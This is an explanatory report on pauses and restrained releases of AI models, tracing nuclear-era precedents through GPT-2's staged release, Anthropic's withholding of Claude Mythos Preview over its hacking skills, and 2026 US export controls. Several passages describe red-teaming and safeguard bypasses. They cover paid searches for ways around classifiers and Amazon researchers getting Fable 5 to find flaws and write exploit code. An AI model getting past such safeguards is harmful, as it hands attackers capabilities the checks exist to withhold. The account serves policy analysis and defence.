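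Skeptics also point out that software is easy to copy, as the encryption controls showed. Supporters of a pause therefore want to control the chips used to train AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide registry of chips and built-in limits on how much computing anyone can use to train a model. Al Ramiah and colleagues base their proposal on the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. They accept that better training methods will reduce the computing a dangerous model needs, so officials would have to keep lowering the limit.

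### Physicists stop publishing

Late in 1938, chemists in Berlin split uranium atoms. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realized that if each splitting atom released enough neutrons to split others, the reaction could spread and perhaps power a bomb. In February 1939 he asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris not to publish work on such neutrons. Joliot-Curie's group found the neutrons in March and published anyway. Szilard and his colleagues held back their own results and asked again by telegram. Joliot-Curie refused, so Szilard's group published too. On 22 April the Paris group reported that each split atom released more than three neutrons. Within days, physicists in Germany wrote to their government about possible uses.

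A second attempt went better. In June 1940 two scientists at Berkeley published the discovery of element 93, a step towards plutonium, and British physicists protested. Gregory Breit, an American physicist, then organized a committee to review sensitive papers before journals printed them. Authors agreed to wait, and the journals recorded when each paper had arrived so that its authors would get credit for being first. Germany had invaded France and broken up the Paris group, which had been the main holdout. Grace suggests a similar system for AI research.

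The silence may have slowed Germany's nuclear project. In 1940 Enrico Fermi's team in New York found that pure graphite would work in a reactor, and kept the result secret. Walther Bothe in Heidelberg concluded in 1941 that graphite wouldn't work, probably because his samples were impure, and the German project relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Historians disagree about how much this mattered, since the project also had far fewer people and much less money than the American one.

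In 2015 Grace judged that Szilard had achieved limited or ambiguous success at best, according to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025). The missing papers had also alerted Soviet physicists, and Soviet spies later penetrated the American bomb project. The philosopher Toby Ord draws a lesson for AI developers who plan to do their safety work in secret at the last minute. He argues that even with wartime security, the main ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind, leaving the developers little time.

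### Almost three years without nuclear tests

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test spread radioactive fallout over inhabited Pacific islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Public alarm grew as the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain kept testing. The three countries began talks in Geneva on 31 October 1958, and they all stopped testing after two final Soviet explosions in early November. Each government had only promised to hold off, at first for a limited time, with no treaty and no inspection of test sites.

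The talks stalled over inspections, because a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on distant instruments. France, which had not promised to stop testing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it exploded a bomb two days later. By early November it had carried out more than 50 tests, including the largest explosion anyone has ever set off. The United States resumed underground tests within about two weeks but wasn't ready to test in the atmosphere until April 1962.

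Optimists can point out that two hostile powers stopped tests of great military value for 34 months on little more than their word. Skeptics can answer that the side that secretly prepared to resume gained an advantage. It is also unclear how many tests the moratorium prevented. There were about 55 tests worldwide in 1957, about 115 in 1958 as governments hurried to finish, almost none in the next two years, about 70 in 1961 and nearly 180 in 1962. The average from 1958 to 1962 was more than 70 a year, well above the rate before the rush. But testing had been increasing anyway, so the total might have been higher without a pause.

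In August 1963 the three countries signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They left underground tests legal to avoid the argument over inspections, since each side could detect the other kinds of test from a distance. The treaty greatly reduced fallout, but France and China refused to sign, and the arms race continued with underground tests.

AI training produces no blast or fallout. AI Impacts notes that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a data center is training a model or updating a search engine. But some of the researchers Hatz reviews think verification could be manageable if inspectors focused on specialized chips, although chips are harder to detect than radioactive material.

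### Two reviews of the comparisons

Vermeer compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and concluded that the best precedent depends on how AI develops. If dangerous models need huge resources and equipment that inspectors can monitor, a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency might work. If the risks are small, private groups could set the standards, as they do for the internet. If dangerous models become easy to build, he prefers the genetic engineering approach, in which researchers and trusted scientific bodies agree on norms. More than one of these conditions can hold at once, because training a frontier model takes enormous computing power but running a downloaded one takes much less.

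He also thought a moratorium on AI research was unlikely to succeed without the kind of agreement on the risks that the biologists had in 1974. A serious incident might produce that agreement.

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object that AI is mostly privately controlled software with many civilian uses, while nuclear weapons are physical objects that states control. Hatz replies that the comparison can still be useful because it supplies concepts such as deterrence, draws attention to policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss.

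One warning comes from the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. The 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons did better because, by one account in the review, each superpower could by then destroy the other and both wanted to keep more countries from getting the bomb.

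Even as a warning, the Baruch Plan is relevant to AI only if the reason it failed, a rival's fear of being locked into second place, also applies to AI. It plausibly does, since an American plan to freeze development today would leave Chinese companies a few months behind.

### What a few cases can prove

Nobody can test what would have happened if the fission papers had been published in the 1940s, or if there had been no test moratorium in the late 1950s. There has also been only one nuclear age, so lessons from it may reflect its particular leaders and crises.

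AI Impacts' list of cases also can't show how often restraint works, because it includes only technological temptations that somebody resisted and leaves out failed attempts at restraint. Maas sees the opposite bias in popular memory, because people forget the weapons that nobody built.

Either bias can be large. Suppose people seriously tried to hold back 100 technologies and succeeded with 20. A historian who finds all the failures but only half the successes will calculate a success rate of 11 percent (10 out of 90). Another who finds all the successes but only a quarter of the failures will calculate 50 percent (20 out of 40).

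A single well-documented case can still refute the claim that restraint is impossible. The test moratorium shows that rival governments can hold back on a valuable military technology, although it is little guide to the odds for AI. Case studies also help explain failures, because letters and archives often reveal who broke an agreement and why. Joliot-Curie had never agreed to wait, and the Soviet Union could prepare its tests unseen. Anyone designing an AI pause can check it for the same weaknesses.

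Researchers could better estimate the odds of halting a technology by starting from proposals rather than outcomes. They could list every serious call for a halt over several decades and find out what happened to each. The 1974 letter on recombinant DNA would count as a success and the 2023 letter on AI as a failure. The list would probably also include many calls that hardly anyone remembers.

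## AI developers delay their own models, 2019 to April 2026

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model it had voluntarily decided to hold back. This was four years before the 2023 open letter asked AI companies to pause. A user could give GPT-2 almost any text, and it could continue for a paragraph or more. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in eight million web pages. On familiar subjects, about half of its attempts read well, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

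### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, or mass-produce abuse and spam. The company therefore released only a small version, with about a twelfth of the parameters, and kept back the full model, its training code and its data. It called the decision an experiment and admitted that it might be wrong. It knew that other researchers could copy the model, but hoped that fewer would do so at first, which would give the field time to discuss what to publish. (Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who worked on GPT-2, later helped found Anthropic.)

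At first OpenAI had no schedule for releasing the larger versions of GPT-2. It adopted staged release in May 2019, and the four sizes came out over nine months. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three largest versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Not reported |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
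| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The largest model's text was only slightly more credible than the next largest model's, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. But researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had also estimated in August that a useful detector would need to be at least 99.9 percent accurate, but its detector caught only about 95 percent of the largest model's text.

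OpenAI staff also monitored online forums where people had organized disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, report that some users discussed misusing GPT-2, mostly in response to press coverage, but showed little technical skill. These discussions had died down by mid-May. The staff found no malicious code but acknowledged that governments and sophisticated criminals would be much harder to observe.

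By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Two master's students at Brown University, neither of whom had worked on language models before, published the weights of a full-sized model before OpenAI did. They argued that many others could do the same and that defenders needed such models to detect machine-written text. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, put the cost of their model at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google supplied.

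OpenAI released its largest version on 5 November, according to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019). Other developers had already made larger models available, but OpenAI kept to its plan to complete a test case. The students' model had come out after OpenAI's August release, so others took between six and nine months to catch up, and the last part of OpenAI's delay achieved nothing.

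It's hard to say whether the delay prevented any harm. OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse, which could mean the precautions worked or there was little danger. The students' release makes the second explanation more likely, because anyone could download a full-sized model before November and OpenAI still saw no attacks. But OpenAI's monitoring would probably have missed a skilled attacker.

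Solaiman and colleagues concluded that developers needed better ways to weigh risks before publication and to talk to one another. OpenAI mostly could not find out how far other groups had got in copying its model, although that determined how much its own delay could achieve. Solaiman and colleagues also suggested vetting research partners once and then letting them use several models, because negotiating a separate agreement with each partner had been slow.

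MIT Technology Review reported at the time that some researchers considered OpenAI's delay a smart precaution, while others considered it a publicity stunt. EFF, the digital rights group that had cracked 56-bit encryption in 1998, criticized OpenAI for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

### Releasing access instead of weights

Each stage of GPT-2's release was irreversible because OpenAI published the weights. Companies later began offering models on their own servers first, but this doesn't always keep the weights secure. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion this way, and the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). Today the leading American companies rarely publish the weights of their best models, so they can stage a release by customer or by permitted task instead of by model size.

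AI developers also do more testing before announcing a model. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, more than 50 outside experts tried to get dangerous or false answers out of it, and OpenAI trained it to refuse harmful requests more often. OpenAI was also preparing a product during those seven months, so outsiders can't tell how much of the wait was for safety.

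Starting in 2023, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks that tie deployment to capability thresholds. A company names a dangerous ability in advance, along with the precautions it must have in place before it releases a model with that ability. The framework doesn't set a release date, and the company can release the model without delay if the precautions are ready.

### A threshold decision in May 2025

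When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its Responsible Scaling Policy required a set of protections called AI Safety Level 3 for any model that could give substantial help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy also required them if Anthropic couldn't yet show that a model fell well short of that threshold.

Anthropic decided that Claude Sonnet 3.7, the model before Opus 4, didn't need level 3 protections but that a model in the near future might. It began preparing them at that point, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). When Opus 4 was ready, Anthropic still couldn't tell whether it had crossed the threshold. The company ruled out the need for an even higher level, switched on the level 3 protections as a precaution, and released the model. It said it might relax the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was less capable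 than feared.

To prevent misuse, Anthropic used separate AI systems called classifiers to check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow range of material on weapons. It also paid outsiders who found ways around the classifiers. To prevent theft of the model's weights, Anthropic adopted more than 100 security controls, including a limit on how fast data could leave the computers that held the weights. If the weights filled a terabyte and the limit were a megabyte a second, for example, copying them would take more than 11 days, which would give the company time to notice.

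A company can change rules it wrote itself. *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on an online forum, accused Anthropic of changing an earlier promise around the time of this decision. One reader replied that Anthropic might not technically have broken the promise, since it hadn't determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. But the reader was unsure how a model that had reached level 3 differed from one that Anthropic merely treated as if it had.

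The third version of Anthropic's policy, in force by April 2026, relies less on thresholds that a model either passes or fails. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP)*, an outside summary, the policy puts more weight on an overall judgment of risk and requires regular public risk reports. If Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, it must also publicly discuss how that model changes the latest report. This approach probably reflects the uncertainty of the tests better, but it gives outsiders fewer definite commitments to hold the company to.

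OpenAI still assigns levels to its models' capabilities, and in 2026 it rated GPT-5.4's hacking ability "high", which calls for safeguards before release. The April 2025 version of its framework allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In the best-known voluntary delay, Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of the model's hacking skills. Anthropic's staff had begun using an early version on 24 February, after a 24-hour check that it was unlikely to damage the company's own systems. The decision to withhold the model did not come from a threshold, and a footnote in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that the Responsible Scaling Policy had not required it.

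Mythos Preview could find unknown flaws in software and write programs to exploit them, mostly without human help. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that it was the first model to complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours. The simulated network had no active defenders and the model started with access to it, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-protected company.

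Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates finding flaws from exploiting known ones, two skills that the announcement had put together. It estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend at exploiting known flaws. It is less clear whether the model was much better than its predecessors at finding flaws, because Anthropic's partners also began spending far more on the search. In curl, a heavily audited program that other AI scanners had already checked, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

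### What the defenders did with the time

Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organizations that maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned. In the meantime, it would develop safeguards and try them first on a less dangerous model.

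Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* update (2026) did not report how many serious flaws the partners had fixed by 22 May, out of their total of 10,000 or more, but some partners had clearly moved quickly. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had helped it find in a previous version.

Open-source projects were slower. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75, or 14 percent. It had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws. Anthropic noted that most of the 90-day disclosure period still lay ahead and that its count probably missed some patches. It also admitted that it was adding to the load of overworked maintainers, some of whom had asked it to slow down. Businesses using a public Claude model on their own code didn't have to wait for a volunteer to read a report, and they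 fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complains that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they couldn't check. Anthropic had published cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) for many unpatched flaws, which will let it prove later what it knew in April but don't help anyone judge the flaws now. Some secrecy was unavoidable because Anthropic could hardly publish the details without helping attackers, but it could, without exposing anyone, have reported how many flaws its partners had fixed.

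### How long the lead lasted

At the launch, Anthropic expected another company to release a model with similar hacking skills in six to 18 months, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). OpenAI released GPT-5.5 about two weeks later. In AISI's first comparison, GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step attack in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview.

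That comparison used an early version of Mythos Preview. AISI later tested a newer version, closer to the one Glasswing's members had, and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

| Test | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 32-step attack on a company network | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| Second simulated attack, which no model had completed before | 3 of 10 attempts | 0 of 10 attempts |
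| Epoch AI's estimate of the lead over the earlier trend | 7 months (likely range 3 to 13) | 3 months (likely range 1 to 5) |

The first row is weak evidence by itself. If Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good and had nine successes between them in 20 attempts, Mythos Preview would get six or more of the nine almost one time in five. Together with the other rows, though, the first row suggests that Mythos Preview has a real lead of perhaps a few months.

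The public version of GPT-5.5 also had strict safeguards, so its release didn't give attackers access to its full capabilities. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model whose safeguards people can remove, took up to five months to appear. The lag was therefore between two weeks and five months, depending on which model counts as the follower. Anthropic had originally forecast a longer lag than either.

### OpenAI's vetted customers

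OpenAI restricted what users could do with its models rather than withholding a whole model. In February 2026 it started Trusted Access for Cyber, a program that lets security workers who verify their identity make requests that the ordinary safeguards might block. On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers in the highest tiers could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its public model trained to refuse less and to analyze software without its source code. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a successor in May, again for a limited group.

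OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues that it is neither practical nor appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". The company wanted objective criteria and increasingly automated checks. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reports that government agencies went through the same vetting as commercial customers.

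This approach reaches small security teams that Anthropic's first list left out, but it depends on the public model's safeguards working and on the identity checks catching impostors. Anthropic's approach depends less on either because few people could use Mythos Preview. The two approaches have since become more similar. In October 2026, Anthropic introduced three tiers of access for security professionals and moved Glasswing's members into one of them.

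### The company as its own regulator

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview within six weeks of first using it. Legislatures rarely pass laws that quickly, and no regulator had as much experience with the model. OpenAI had the same advantage on a smaller scale with GPT-2, because it released the model in stages and could change its plan after each one as new evidence came in.

Nobody can make the company keep to its plan. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required*, another forum post, argues that Anthropic missed its own policy's deadline, partly because its launch partners had the model before the public announcement. Anthropic said that many partners had been using it for several weeks by then. A drug regulator that misses such a deadline loses some of its fee income, but Anthropic faced only criticism.

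The choice of recipients also matters commercially. Glasswing's launch partners included some of the world's richest technology companies, which could secure their products while smaller competitors waited. Anthropic answered that flaws in widely used software endanger everyone who depends on it. In June it added about 150 organizations from more than 15 countries, including water, power and healthcare providers. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people, and accepts that hundreds of thousands of organizations and individuals will eventually need such tools.

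A neutral body could choose the recipients instead. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed a "staged release board" to do this, partly because outside testers may hesitate to publish unflattering results if the developer can cut off their access. Anthropic has suggested that an independent organization might eventually take over work like Glasswing, but it chose the project's members itself in April 2026.

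Schneier calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denies that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's analysis partly supports him on finding flaws but shows that Mythos had a large lead in exploiting them. The announcement could be accurate and still be good advertising. It introduced about 50 important organizations to a product that Anthropic planned to charge them for once their free credits ran out. But Anthropic also gave up whatever it could have earned by selling its best model to everyone else.

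Anthropic also set the condition for ending the delay, which was developing strong enough safeguards. It gave no date and named no one outside the company to judge whether the safeguards were strong enough. By the end of April, it no longer had complete freedom over the timing. The White House had urged it, on national security grounds, not to give more organizations access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Axios.

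## The US government holds back AI models, May to July 2026

The White House's request in April was informal, and Anthropic was already keeping Mythos Preview from the public. In May, CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing center, announced security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had made similar agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and had since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Companies took part voluntarily, so CAISI couldn't stop a release even if it found a problem.

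### Ninety days become thirty

President Trump planned to go further by signing an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in front of technology executives on 21 May, but he cancelled the ceremony. He said that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting*).

The draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days before the developer gave it to outside partners. Some industry officials had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The analysis also says that David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser, reportedly raised concerns just before Trump cancelled. Trump signed the order privately on 2 June, with the limit cut to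 30 days and little else changed. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the signed text nearly identical to a draft that leaked in May.

The shorter period makes sense if the worry was losing the lead over China. A 90-day review could have lasted longer than that lead, which by Raschka's count was 64 days when Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out that November.

The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days, until 1 August, to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking skills. The director of the NSA would decide which models were skilled enough to count as "covered frontier models". Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass them. Developers also can't work out alone whether their next model will qualify, so the order invites them to ask during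 development.

The developer of a covered model could give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", whom officials would help to choose. The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though O'Brien describes the period as up to a month before public release. The order sets no limit on how long partners may have the model before the public does, so the public could wait much longer.

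The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory licence to develop or release a model. This provision covers only powers that might come from that section, and a later clause leaves the agencies' existing powers intact, so the order does not guarantee that no company will need permission.

Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute welcomed the voluntary approach but worried that the government could use the NSA director's discretion against companies it was fighting with, such as Anthropic. Ten days later the government did act against Anthropic, but through the Commerce Department and under a different law.

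### A letter on a Friday evening

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing. Officials had helped test Fable 5 beforehand. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

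Researchers at Amazon then reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The report reached the government. According to *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026), a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, apparently helped prompt what followed.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. The Commerce Department had fairly regularly used such letters to require licences for selling chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). This letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model. The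 requirement applied "until further notice", according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report in News Times. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented one of Anthropic's customers against the government.

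The rule also applied inside the United States, because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreign person there as an export (a "deemed export"). The letter therefore covered, for example, a Canadian engineer working in Chicago and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

To keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of the person behind every request. Asking users wouldn't have been enough, because a spy could lie. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the added difficulty that many requests come from other companies' software, which passes along its users' questions or runs automatically. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening. Its older models stayed available.

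### How serious was the bypass?

Lutnick feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to the Reuters report, but his letter gave little evidence of this danger. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official gave a further reason two days later, saying that the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. The Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) mentions a concern that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos, but doesn't give a source.

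The government had a reasonable case for acting quickly. Anthropic considered the underlying model better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, and Fable 5's safeguards were meant to keep the public from using those skills. If Amazon's researchers could get past some of the safeguards within days, a foreign intelligence service might get past more. Officials couldn't be sure on Friday evening how many of the safeguards the method could get past, and if they had waited to find out, anyone could have used the model in the meantime.

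Anthropic set out its objections the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said it had seen the method reveal only a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It also said nobody had found a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. Anthropic argued that narrow bypasses exist for every developer's safeguards, so if one justified a recall, no company could release a new frontier model. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a fair and transparent legal process based on technical facts.

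More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company. Anthropic later published tests in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) in which several weaker models found the same flaws that Amazon had reported. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7, could also write the exploit demonstration.

These results are good evidence that the abilities in Amazon's report were not unusual, even though Anthropic stood to benefit from that finding. They are weaker evidence about what a determined attacker might have done with more time. But the government never published evidence of a worse bypass, and it lifted the controls after Anthropic fixed this one.

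Attackers could already get the abilities in Amazon's report elsewhere, so the follower lag for those abilities was zero and holding back Fable 5 gained no time. For the full skills of Mythos 5, the lag was about five months, judging by AISI's later comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A hold of a few weeks could have delayed the danger from those skills by the same few weeks, but only if somebody was about to unlock them.

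Some observers suspected a different motive. In February Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Dean Ball, a former Trump administration official, who couldn't tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous its models were. According to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), Politico reported that Amodei had resisted requests to take Fable 5 down voluntarily. If so, officials may have issued the order because those requests had failed.

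### Back online in two steps

Anthropic's engineers met officials almost daily. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask what would end the restrictions and who would decide. They also asked whether the department had tested other models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*).

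Lutnick eased the restrictions on Mythos 5 first. On 26 June he exempted more than 100 trusted partners, all American companies and agencies, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. Fable 5 stayed offline. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, but officials could check the list of partners, while almost anyone could sign up for Fable 5.

On 30 June, after 18 days, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the withdrawal letter based the decision on Anthropic's commitments to look for and address security risks, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring the controls back if Anthropic broke these commitments or "should circumstances change". Spencer Fane points out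 that the letter didn't define those circumstances or give Anthropic a right to a hearing or an appeal.

The main technical fix was a new classifier, trained to recognize the behavior in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. At exactly 99 percent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of getting past it at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰), if the attempts were independent. Anthropic says the answers that get through lack the detail an attacker would need. Its monitoring might also detect so many attempts.

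After the repair, the classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered them extraordinarily strong. That assessment makes it harder to tell what else was fixed during the 18 days.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a common scale for the severity of bypasses. The scale would rate each bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily somebody could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score very low on the first measure, judging by Anthropic's tests. An agreed scale could help officials decide when to act, although it would be used to judge the same companies that wrote it.

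### Was the order legal?

Lutnick's letter relied on two powers, which the law firm Mayer Brown examines in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an export will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

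An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power over emerging technologies before. Mayer Brown considers several parts of the order new.

The most basic question is whether using a model over the internet is an export. A foreign customer receives answers, while the model stays on an American computer. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the Commerce Department had advised companies that remote access to software was not an export if it transferred no code or technology, and that advice was still on its website. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

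The department had also never treated a model itself as controlled technology. A rule from January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, covered only the weights. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter didn't identify any such item. The regulations mention "models" as a form that technology can take, but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, before anyone had models like these in mind.

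The regulation on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but the order applied to all foreigners, including citizens of close allies. Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for fearing foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using that fear to justify a worldwide rule. The House members also asked about procedure, because the 2018 act requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology.

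The government's reading is defensible because someone who can query a hacking model gets most of its value without having a copy, so advice written for ordinary cloud software may no longer protect the country. But that is a reason to change the rules openly, and a private letter to one company gave nobody else a chance to comment.

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion mainly argued that the order went beyond what export law allows, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* reports that Legion dropped the case once the models were available again. As in Bernstein's encryption case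 in 1999, the government relaxed its rules before a court could make a final ruling.

### A request to OpenAI

OpenAI had been showing officials its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month, starting before the order against Anthropic. In late June two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy, asked the company to release it only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities.

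OpenAI's Sam Altman spoke to Lutnick on 24 June. According to Axios, Lutnick wanted to be sure that all the relevant agencies had tested and approved the model. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic's Mythos* describes a blunter conversation, in which Lutnick warned Altman not to release the model publicly without the agencies' approval. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources. Altman then told staff in a memo obtained by The Information that the government would be "approving access customer by customer".

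The preview began on 26 June with about 20 companies. OpenAI had thought it might have to stagger the release, but it hadn't expected such tight limits, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In Wired's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, executives said the company had sent the government a list of customers and received feedback on it, but they couldn't say how officials made their choices. They also said the voluntary framework promised in the executive order didn't exist yet. Officials didn't complete it until August.

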